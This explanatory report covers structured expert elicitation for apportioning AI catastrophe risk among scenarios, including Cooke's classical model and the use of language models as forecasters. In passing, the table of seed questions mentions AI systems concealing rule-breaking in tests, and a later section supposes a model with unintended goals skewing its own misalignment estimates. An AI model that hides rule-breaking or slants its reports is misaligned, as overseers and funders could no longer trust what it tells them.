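There is no correct mix of experts, but the organisers can at least choose one before they know anybody's answers. They can list the kinds of knowledge the scenarios call for, such as machine learning, biosecurity and the history of coups, and reserve places for each. They can also record who declined to take part.

Distinguished experts do not always express uncertainty well. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 panels in which 530 experts had estimated quantities from their own fields. By the usual 5% test, about three quarters of the experts were not calibrated. Knowledge does help, though. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution did significantly better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and precision.

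Members then attend a briefing, where they learn what each scenario includes and practise giving probabilities. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, a study of African wildlife, the organisers held hour-long online meetings and often revised their categories after experts commented on them. They then sent out a recording, written instructions and a spreadsheet. The foundation should use this stage to settle borderline cases, such as the military coup that AI systems later take over. Otherwise some of the disagreement in the answers will only be about definitions.

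### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The best-known procedures are Delphi, which dates from the 1950s; a more recent variant called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"); and the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). After the briefing, all three start with private estimates, so that nobody simply follows the first or most senior speaker, but they differ in what happens next.

| Step | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
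|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | Members answer a questionnaire privately | Members look into the question and answer privately | Members write down their own estimates at a meeting |
| Feedback | Organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, often with reasons | Members compare anonymous answers and discuss the reasons | A facilitator shows everyone's estimates as curves, and members discuss them |
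| Revision | Members answer privately again, once or several times | Members answer privately a second time | The group works out one joint distribution |
| Aggregation | Organisers combine the final answers by a formula | Organisers combine the second answers by a formula | The joint distribution is the result |

Delphi members never have to meet, so a panel can include hundreds of people in many countries. But a written summary makes it hard to ask someone what they meant. IDEA lets participants discuss what they meant without requiring them to agree. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, for example, participants tried to agree on the meaning of terms but not on scores, which stayed anonymous in both rounds.

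*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes a SHELF meeting in more detail. Members first practise on a toy problem, then declare any vested interests and say what evidence they will rely on. For each quantity, they give a minimum and a maximum before the median and quartiles, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For the joint distribution, the facilitator asks what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing all the evidence and hearing the discussion, and nobody has to give up their own opinion. If the members still hold two incompatible theories, they can produce two distributions.

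Williams and colleagues also compared methods on questions with known answers, using a panel that met in March 2019 to help plan a trial of a test for motor neurone disease. SHELF did best, ahead of an equal-weight average and of Cooke's model, described below. All three beat the individual experts, but one panel is not enough evidence for a general ranking. In *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, IDEA's developers report that their method helped groups predict which research findings would replicate.

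IDEA seems the best fit for scenario shares. If half the panel gives misalignment 20% and half gives it 80%, the foundation needs to know that, and a joint figure of 50% would hide it. The discussion can still clear up misunderstandings, even if it changes as few minds as it did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

The IDEA protocol recommends averaging the members' lower, best and upper estimates, although *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)* calls the evidence for this mixed. Cooke and colleagues give an example of how it can go wrong. One expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions instead keeps both ranges possible.

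The organisers should record each member's first and revised estimates, the reasons for them, the exact wording of the questions and the rule for combining the estimates. They can publish the individual estimates without names, so that a funder who dislikes the combining rule can apply a different one.

### Cooke's classical model

A simple average treats all experts as equally reliable. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed the classical model to weight them by tested performance. Besides the questions of interest, experts answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each question, they state three quantiles, the values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

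These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert is calibrated, the truth should fall below her lowest value 5% of the time, in each of the two middle bins 45% of the time, and above her highest value 5% of the time. With 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The calibration score measures how well the actual counts fit. In the notation of Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, one first calculates

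T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the fraction of true answers in bin k and pₖ is the expected fraction. (An empty bin adds zero.) T is zero when the fit is perfect. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as T. That is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, fit this badly or worse. Unlike the Brier score, a higher calibration score is better.

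An expert could get a good calibration score with uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% on each side. The score for the question is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the fraction of the interval that bin k covers. It is zero for someone who spreads her probability evenly over the whole interval, and it rises as she concentrates it. The analyst averages it over all the seed questions.

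An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score. If her calibration score is below a cut-off, her weight is zero. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting combination of the experts' answers on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of the two scores.

### A worked example

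Three invented advisers, Anna, Ben and Carla, answer 20 seed questions. On one of them, the interval runs from 0 to 100 and Ben's quantiles are 30, 40 and 60, so his bins cover 30%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the interval. His information score for this question is

0.05 ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.1) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.2) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.4) = 0.85

Suppose his average over all 20 questions is also 0.85. Anna gives wider ranges and averages 0.13, while Carla gives very narrow ones and averages 2.27.

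| Adviser | True answers in each bin | T | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 20% |
| Ben | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 80% |
| Carla | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 | 2.27 | 0.0003 | 0% |

Half of the true answers fell outside Carla's 90% ranges, so her precision was mostly overconfidence. A cut-off of 0.05 removes her, but she would have had almost no weight without it. Ben gets four times Anna's weight because he was much more precise and only slightly overconfident.

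If Anna gives misalignment a share of 50%, Ben 20% and Carla 80%, the equal-weight average is 50%, but Cooke's weights give 26%. The result depends heavily on a few answers. If one more true answer had fallen below Ben's range, his counts would have been 3, 7, 8 and 2, his calibration score 0.27 and his weight 63%. Misalignment's share would then have been 31%. If the best cut-off had been above 0.62, only Anna's estimate would have counted, and the share would have been 50%.

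### Does weighting beat a simple average?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports that, in early tests, the model scored higher than equal weighting in 44 of 45 panels. But the researchers used the same seed questions and the same measure, the product of calibration and information, both to set the weights and to test the model.

A fairer test uses some seed questions to set the weights and others to check them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews such tests. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 panels and found that the model performed better in nine, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 panels, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

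Colson and Cooke object that leaving out one question at a time biases the test against the model. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. The coin lands heads five times and tails five times, so the experts deserve equal weight and their combined forecast for heads is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the weighted forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. If the analyst leaves out one of the heads instead, the weights shift towards the second expert, and the missing head also gets only 32%.

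Their own test uses 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to check them, and repeats this for every possible split (45 splits for ten questions). The model did better than equal weighting in 26 of 33 panels. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 panels, and the model did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of the model doing better in at least 42 panels would be about one in five million.

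However, the product of the two scores still determined which method won. On calibration alone, equal weighting did better, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. The model won because its ranges were narrower. An engineer who needs a usable estimate might accept the lower calibration score in exchange for narrower ranges, since both scores are respectable (a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5). A funder worried about rare catastrophes has less reason to reward narrow ranges, because they cut off the tails of the distribution, where the catastrophes are.

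Cooke and colleagues also measured how far central estimates were from the truth. Averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.65 times as large as those from a version of the classical model, and 1.46 times as large as those from averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for whole distributions and combining those instead of the medians. Weighting by performance reduced the error by only about another 12%, and in this comparison the weights came from the same questions used to measure the errors.

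Performance weights make sense only if some experts are better than others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each seed question among a panel's members, 1,000 times per panel. If differences in performance were just luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 panels, the experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, whereas chance would produce only two or three such panels. The differences between experts are therefore real in most panels, though Cooke and colleagues expect that luck alone could explain them in about a fifth of the panels.

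It is harder to tell which expert is better. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, while most panels use between 10 and 20 seed questions. In a 2018 panel on ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using only 13 of the questions, eight experts received some weight under at least one choice of 13. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from none to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out.

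Calleo points out that the answers to seed questions often share a common cause, which weakens the evidence further. If a panel has to estimate the number of terrorist attacks in eight regions and violence rises worldwide, a calibrated expert can guess too low on all eight. In his simulations, the test behind the calibration score wrongly rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts, when it should reject 5%. He estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in each of three published panels carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In one of these panels, on political violence, the usual method gave 98% of the weight to one expert out of 15, whose calibration score was below 0.001. Correcting for the common cause lowered that weight to 85%, but the panel still looked poorly calibrated overall.

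The same problem affects the tests of the model. If an expert always guesses high and the true answers all turn out to be high, he will do well on both halves of the seed questions, and shuffling his answers will make the panel look worse. His habit would count as skill in all of these tests, but it might not help him with the next problem. Calleo recommends keeping related questions together when dividing them. But the flawed scores did little damage in his simulations, because most of the experts who were penalised really were miscalibrated.

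### Seed questions about AI catastrophe

People have used the classical model for events without a close precedent. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts privately gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of price changes under a specific scenario. Their weights depended on how well they answered seed questions, which are related questions with known answers. Food prices change all the time, so the seed questions could be about the same kind of quantity as the forecasts. There are no comparably close seed questions for AI catastrophes.

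Williams and colleagues pass on two pieces of advice about choosing seed questions. Questions about the future are better than questions about the past, and questions from the experts' own field are better than questions from a neighbouring one. Cooke and colleagues suggest looking for measurements that somebody has made but not yet published. AI companies and testing organisations have plenty of those. The questions below are invented:

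| Scenario | Possible seed question | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | In a finished but unpublished test, in what percentage of runs did an AI system conceal that it had broken a rule? | Whether people could stop a much more capable system |
| Misuse | In an unpublished trial, how many of 50 novices completed a laboratory task with AI help? | Whether anyone with such help would attempt mass killing |
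| Power concentration | In a given set of countries and years, what percentage of attempted coups succeeded? | Whether AI would let a leader do without soldiers and officials |

Each of these measures knowledge of one early step in a scenario, while experts disagree most about the later steps. Nobody has shown that accuracy on the early steps predicts accuracy on the later ones, and in the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no relationship to estimates of long-run risk. The classical model also tests how well people state ranges for quantities, whereas the foundation wants the probabilities of events that happen once or never.

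Questions about AI progress are the easiest to write, but their answers all depend on how fast AI improves. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no set of them, however large, is more informative than about 15 independent questions. A set of 50 benchmark questions would mostly reward whoever guessed the pace of progress correctly. If that person also had unusual views about misalignment, those views could determine the budget.

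The foundation should therefore include seed questions but not let them decide the shares alone. An adviser who sees half the answers fall outside her 90% ranges during the briefing may widen her next ones. Seed questions can also identify members whose answers are close to random. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which applied Cooke's weights to language models, found that weighting helps most when a panel has such members. The organisers can publish the shares with equal weights and with performance weights. If the two results are as far apart as 50% and 26%, the funder should ask which expert and which questions are responsible.

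### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi panel on 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to weapons. They published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

The 272 members came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The organisers recruited through direct invitations, recommendations from other members and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through recommendations, 163 (20%) took part. Most members worked at universities or other research organisations, nine worked at leading AI companies, and 79% were from Europe or North America.

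Members rated only the risks on which they considered themselves experts, about eight each on average. For each one they distributed 100 points over five levels of harm in the five years to September 2030:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | None, but moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
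| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | Over $100 billion |

The full scale covered ten areas of harm, including privacy, civil rights and democracy. For democracy, a catastrophe meant global democratic collapse or lasting authoritarian rule. Members gave one set of points for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and another for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts.

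The first round took place in September. In October and November, members saw charts of everyone's points, the anonymous written comments, and AI-generated summaries of those comments. They could then revise their earlier answers, which the organisers had pre-filled. Of the members, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic:

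| Risk | Members with expertise | Average severity | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
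| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 10% or less |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm, whether a person or an AI uses them. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. Misalignment, which has its own category, fell from about 17% to 9% with mitigations. Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10%, at 12% and 11%, and no risk fell below 5%.

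The organisers also asked all members to name the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by power centralisation with 24%. Members judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave governments and developers of general-purpose AI the main responsibility for reducing the risks.

### What the percentages mean

Dividing each of these figures by their sum does not give meaningful shares for the foundation's scenarios, because the results are not shares of existential risk or of any other well-defined total. Misalignment would go from 17% to 30%, weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 38%, and power centralisation from 18% to 32%.

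First, the catastrophes differ greatly in size. A loss of $100 billion is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, yet it counts the same as human extinction. Someone thinking about money could therefore reasonably give power centralisation a much higher figure than someone thinking about deaths. The threshold was originally $10 billion, but the organisers raised it after six people had tested the questionnaire, because some AI risks may already cost more than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level.

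The categories also overlap. If a terrorist uses an AI system to design a pathogen, the event fits both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", as the paper acknowledges. A race between companies might also have been a cause. Adding up the 24 probabilities would count some catastrophes several times.

Different people also rated different risks. Only 34 members claimed expertise in environmental harm, against 125 in misalignment. The paper raises the possibility that experts are especially worried about their own subject. This worry may be stronger in some fields than in others. The 95% intervals account only for the chance of having drawn a different sample of similar people, yet they still overlap for all five risks in the table. The order of the top five therefore means little, especially as their average severities differ by only 0.05.

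The scale itself may have pushed the answers toward 20%, which is what each of the five levels gets in an equal split. Dangerous capabilities at 21.5% and weapons at 21.0% are very close to that. Members were not simply splitting evenly, because that would give an average severity of 3.0 instead of almost 3.5. But the mixture model from the discussion of scenario lists shows how a weaker pull would matter. If the equal split has a weight of 0.2, it adds 4 points to every level. A reported 21.5% then corresponds to evidence for 22%, a reported 10% to evidence for 7.5%, and a reported 5% to evidence for about 1%. So the correction would hardly change the highest figures, but some of the 18 risks would drop below 10%, and the finding that no risk fell below 5% would mean very little. (The weight can't be much higher than this. At 0.25, the equal split alone would account for the whole 5%.)

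A few high answers can also raise an average considerably. If nine members say 3% and one says 73%, the average is 10%. The paper reports that members disagreed most about how much probability to put on the catastrophic level, so the typical member may well have given less than the average.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

A 10% chance of catastrophe from each of 18 risks doesn't necessarily make at least one catastrophe almost certain. If the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, which leaves an 85% chance of at least one. The paper warns against this calculation in a footnote, because the organisers didn't ask about the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

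The chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on how correlated they are. If the 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and always happened together, the chance of at least one would be 10%. In a less extreme case, AI development has a 20% chance of going badly wrong. If it does, each catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening, and otherwise none can happen. Each still has an overall probability of 10%, but the chance of at least one is almost exactly 20%. The published averages fit all these cases. They only imply that the chance of at least one is no lower than the highest single figure, 21.5%.

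The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists the 18 risks first among its findings. It says that they "carry" a 10% probability or more, and in the next sentence attributes this to the experts. The paper more carefully describes the figures as summaries of belief and the 10% threshold as a convenient reference point, and says that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across that threshold.

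### Comparison with other forecasts

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times that. The paper attributes the gap to definitions, since an event in the tournament had to kill about 800 million people to count as a catastrophe. This difference must explain much of the gap, but how much is unknown because no group answered both questions.

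The paper also says its figures are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. It cites a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is a weak check, since anything from 1% to 100% is within a factor of ten of 10%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey allows a closer comparison. Its median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. That is about 18% for every five years if the risk stays constant, and less for the first five if it grows. The Delphi panel gave similar probabilities to single categories of risk, even though its financial threshold was the same and its threshold for deaths was far higher. Although the Delphi scale also includes harms to democracy and privacy, and its results are averages rather than medians, the comparison suggests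 that the Delphi figures are on the high side. The Delphi paper notes that the panelists are specialists without a forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such a panel may be more worried than their colleagues.

### What mitigation changed

The difference between the two policy scenarios may be more useful to a funder than either set of probabilities. It is also less distorted by the pull toward an equal split, which adds the same number of points under both policies. Subtracting cancels those points, though the result still somewhat understates the real difference. Mitigation lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, 8 for misalignment and 7 for power centralisation.

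These estimates don't yet show where money would do the most good. The organisers described each mitigation in a single sentence to avoid steering the answers, so one member may have imagined a few safety tests and another an international treaty. According to the paper, the larger reductions may reflect mitigations that are more effective or already under way, or just higher starting estimates, which have further to fall. The panel also did not estimate what any of the mitigations would cost.

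A follow-up round could fill some of these gaps by asking every member, whatever their field, two questions. In the first, members would assume that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 and divide 100 points among misalignment, misuse, power concentration and "other", with a rule for mixed cases. In the second, they would estimate how much a specific $10 million programme against each scenario would lower that scenario's probability.

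## Language models as forecasters and panel members

Human panels are slow. The Delphi study of 272 experts took about nine months from the first answers to publication. A funder who learns something new in the meantime, or decides to split one scenario into two, needs another round. Large language models can answer the new questions the same day.

According to Lorenz and Fritz (2026) in *Scalable Delphi*, a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and its experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of ransomware risk with a language model in every role, which took 11 minutes and cost $11. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

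### How the models compare with people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems about events that have not happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model in October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. Models had already overtaken the public, whose median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year.

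By July 2026 the best AI systems were roughly as accurate as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for the other two companies, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* notes that the superforecasters' median still ranked first overall that month. But Cassi's system had moved ahead of it on questions taken from prediction markets. In April superforecasters had led on those questions by 80.3 points to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

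Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. In the table, zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
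| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest result, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), appeared on 1 December 2026. The professionals' lead over the bots was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, a bot was in first place on 20 August and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

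### What the tests ask

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset questions" from data series on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. "Market questions" come from four forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. Metaculus writes its own questions, which in spring 2026 included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Metaculus settled all of that season's questions within about five months.

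Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench last questioned superforecasters in 2024, when they worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The institute has to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus comparison doesn't need the adjustment, because its professionals answer the current questions, and it also combines their forecasts. Even so, their lead has almost disappeared.

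Good Judgment also objected that ForecastBench showed forecasters the current market price. This objection matters more for AI catastrophes, because the foundation's three scenarios have no informed market price to start from. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the price they had been given, and that none demonstrably beat it. The superforecasters' median was one of two entrants that came close, so the objection applies to people as well.

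Scenario shares are also conditional forecasts, since they assume that an AI catastrophe occurs. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought that the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to study the problem. Unlike with a real decision such as a grant, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

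### A Delphi panel made of personas

Lorenz and Fritz tested language models on a task closer to the foundation's. Their procedure follows the human Delphi method:

1. The organisers write five personas, such as a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer, and give each one to a separate copy of the same model.
2. Each copy receives the same question and evidence. It returns an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons.
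3. Another copy acts as mediator. It summarises the estimates and the main arguments on each side, without saying which persona gave them.
4. The five copies receive the summary and revise their estimates. The organisers take the mean or median.

The quantities of interest, such as the chance that a certain kind of attacker succeeds, have no known true value. Lorenz and Fritz therefore ran three indirect tests, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

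The researchers first tested the personas on questions with known answers, using three benchmarks that record how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one agent's success rate and had the personas estimate it from the other agents' rates. Across the benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average. This test used only one round, so it did not measure the value of the mediator or the revisions.

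The next test varied the evidence. Without the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation was −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. With both names, it rose to 0.97 and 0.92, mostly because of the agents' names. Negative correlations can arise without the names because the average of the remaining rates is slightly lower when the hidden rate is high, so guesses near that average tend to be lower when the hidden rate is higher.

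Finally, they compared the models with human panels from three published studies. In one, experts estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with help from language models of different abilities. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, and Opus 4.1's by 13, while two human panels differed from each other by 17. Agreement was worse for open-ended quantities. The experts' median estimate of how many groups would carry out one kind of ransomware attack if they had a very capable model was 30, compared with 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1. In a study of melting ice sheets, both models' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure.

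### Why a high correlation does not establish calibration

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. It stays the same if one adds a constant to every estimate or doubles them all. Suppose the right probabilities for the foundation's scenarios are 3%, 1% and 1%, and a model gives 7%, 5% and 5%. The correlation is 1, but the model's total risk is 17% instead of 5%, and misalignment's share of it is 41% instead of 60%.

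A forecaster can also get a high correlation just by knowing which types of task are easier. On the BountyBench benchmark, agents repaired 25% to 90% of the security flaws but detected at most 12.5%. Anyone who knows that repairing is easier than detecting can get a high correlation without knowing anything about the agents. GPT-5.1's correlation was 0.97 over all the tasks, but the models averaged 0.71 within a single type of task.

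Lorenz and Fritz measured calibration separately, and the results were good. Within groups of similar estimates, the typical gap between the average estimate and the true success rate was 1.6 to 4.1 points. In the Brier score decomposition, miscalibration was 0.006 and resolution was 0.040. The largest gap on one benchmark came when the hidden agent was better than any agent the personas had been shown, which is a bad sign for scenarios that go beyond past experience. The stated ranges were too narrow to rely on, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

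None of this tests very small probabilities. Two of the benchmarks have only 40 tasks for each success rate, which is too few to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. A short record without disasters has the same limitation.

### Five personas are not five experts

Averaging helps when people make different mistakes. Copies of one model share their training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of five personas of one model have a correlation of 0.9, they count as 1.09 independent experts under the formula given earlier for overlapping questions, and a hundred such personas would count as 1.11.

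In the ransomware study, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round, and by only 0.5 after the mediator's summary. Near-consensus in such a panel may therefore just be one model giving much the same answer several times. Giving all five copies the same "superforecaster" persona changed the malware estimates by only 2 to 3 points, so the specialists' biographies added little.

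A question about ransom payments shows how a shared mistake can survive discussion. The briefing gave an average payment of $550,000 and the share of victims who pay as 30%. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, but four of the five personas on each model started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The human experts all used the right figure. The only correct Opus persona first estimated $575,000, then lowered its estimate to $275,000 after the mediator's summary described it as unusually high.

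The best response is to mix models from different developers. Estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it, so discussion removed little of this variety. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using first-round disagreement and differences between models as signs of uncertainty, instead of the final spread. But mixing models is only a partial remedy, because eight of the ten personas made the ransom mistake, across two developers' models. Adding models indiscriminately doesn't help. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the best ten.

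### Published estimates in the training data

A model may have seen the answers to a test during training. Lorenz and Fritz checked for this by asking the models for the success rates on one benchmark without giving them any other results. The average errors were 19 points for GPT-5.1 and 13 for Opus 4.1, about three to four times as large as in the main test. Memory alone therefore can't explain the models' accuracy.

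That check does not solve the problem for AI catastrophes, where the training data contain other people's opinions but not the answer. Carlsmith's six probabilities and the 2020 survey of scenario shares have been online for years. A model that gives similar numbers may be repeating them, and if so, its agreement with experts is not evidence that they are right.

Counting a language model that reproduces published estimates as an extra panel member counts those estimates twice. Suppose ten experts give misalignment an average share of 40%, while the published estimates average 60%. Adding five model personas that repeat the published figure raises the panel's average to 47% without providing any new information.

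Human experts have read the same publications, and panels do not exclude them for it. But experts can say which estimates they have read, and organisers can choose members who disagree with those estimates. Organisers can test a model by changing the facts in the briefing and checking whether its answer changes. If the model still gives misalignment 5% when the briefing describes a world with strong safeguards, it is probably repeating a figure from its training data.

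### When the model judges AI

Developers train their models in how to discuss AI, so a model's estimate of misalignment risk may reflect its developer's choices as much as the evidence. If the model had goals that nobody intended, its estimate of this risk would be even less trustworthy. A bias in the misalignment estimate alone would distort every scenario's share, as breaking only one scenario into steps can.

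The malware study gives no sign that models generally play down the dangers of AI. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either human panel, and GPT-5.1 roughly matched the more worried panel. However, the study was about misuse, so it can't rule out a bias in how models judge misalignment risk.

The evidence of error is clearer for the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that human forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress since the 2022 tournament. Replacing them with models would not have corrected the error. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which it did in September.

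Human experts can be biased about AI too, especially if their employer builds it or their funding depends on AI being seen as dangerous. Researchers can check for bias in language models by comparing answers from rival companies' models, and by repeating the question with "AI system" replaced by a description of an unnamed technology with the same abilities. A large change in the answer would suggest bias, though the new wording might also remove relevant evidence.

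### Uses that survive the objections

These problems matter less when organisers are more interested in how an answer changes than in the answer itself. The foundation could give several models the four-item and six-item lists from the earlier example. If misuse gets a larger total share on the list that splits it into separate items, the models' answers show partition dependence, and the experts' answers may too. Unlike a person, a model can answer each version in a new session, with no memory of the other.

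Testing ten versions of the list on three models, with 20 repetitions each, would take 600 answers. Calls in Lorenz and Fritz's studies cost about 3 to 76 cents each, so the total would be about $20 to $450. The repetitions would reduce random variation in each model's answers, but they would not add experts. A list may affect models' answers more or less strongly than people's, so organisers should use the results to choose which versions to test on the human panel, not to correct the panel's shares.

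Models can also find ambiguous questions before the experts see them. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that the ransom question concerned victims who pay, every persona's estimate for the least capable AI came within 6% of $550,000. The foundation could do the same with its borderline cases. It should not rely only on the reasons a model gives with its answer. Opus 4.1's written reasons never mentioned the $165,000, which appeared only in the text it generated while working out the answer.

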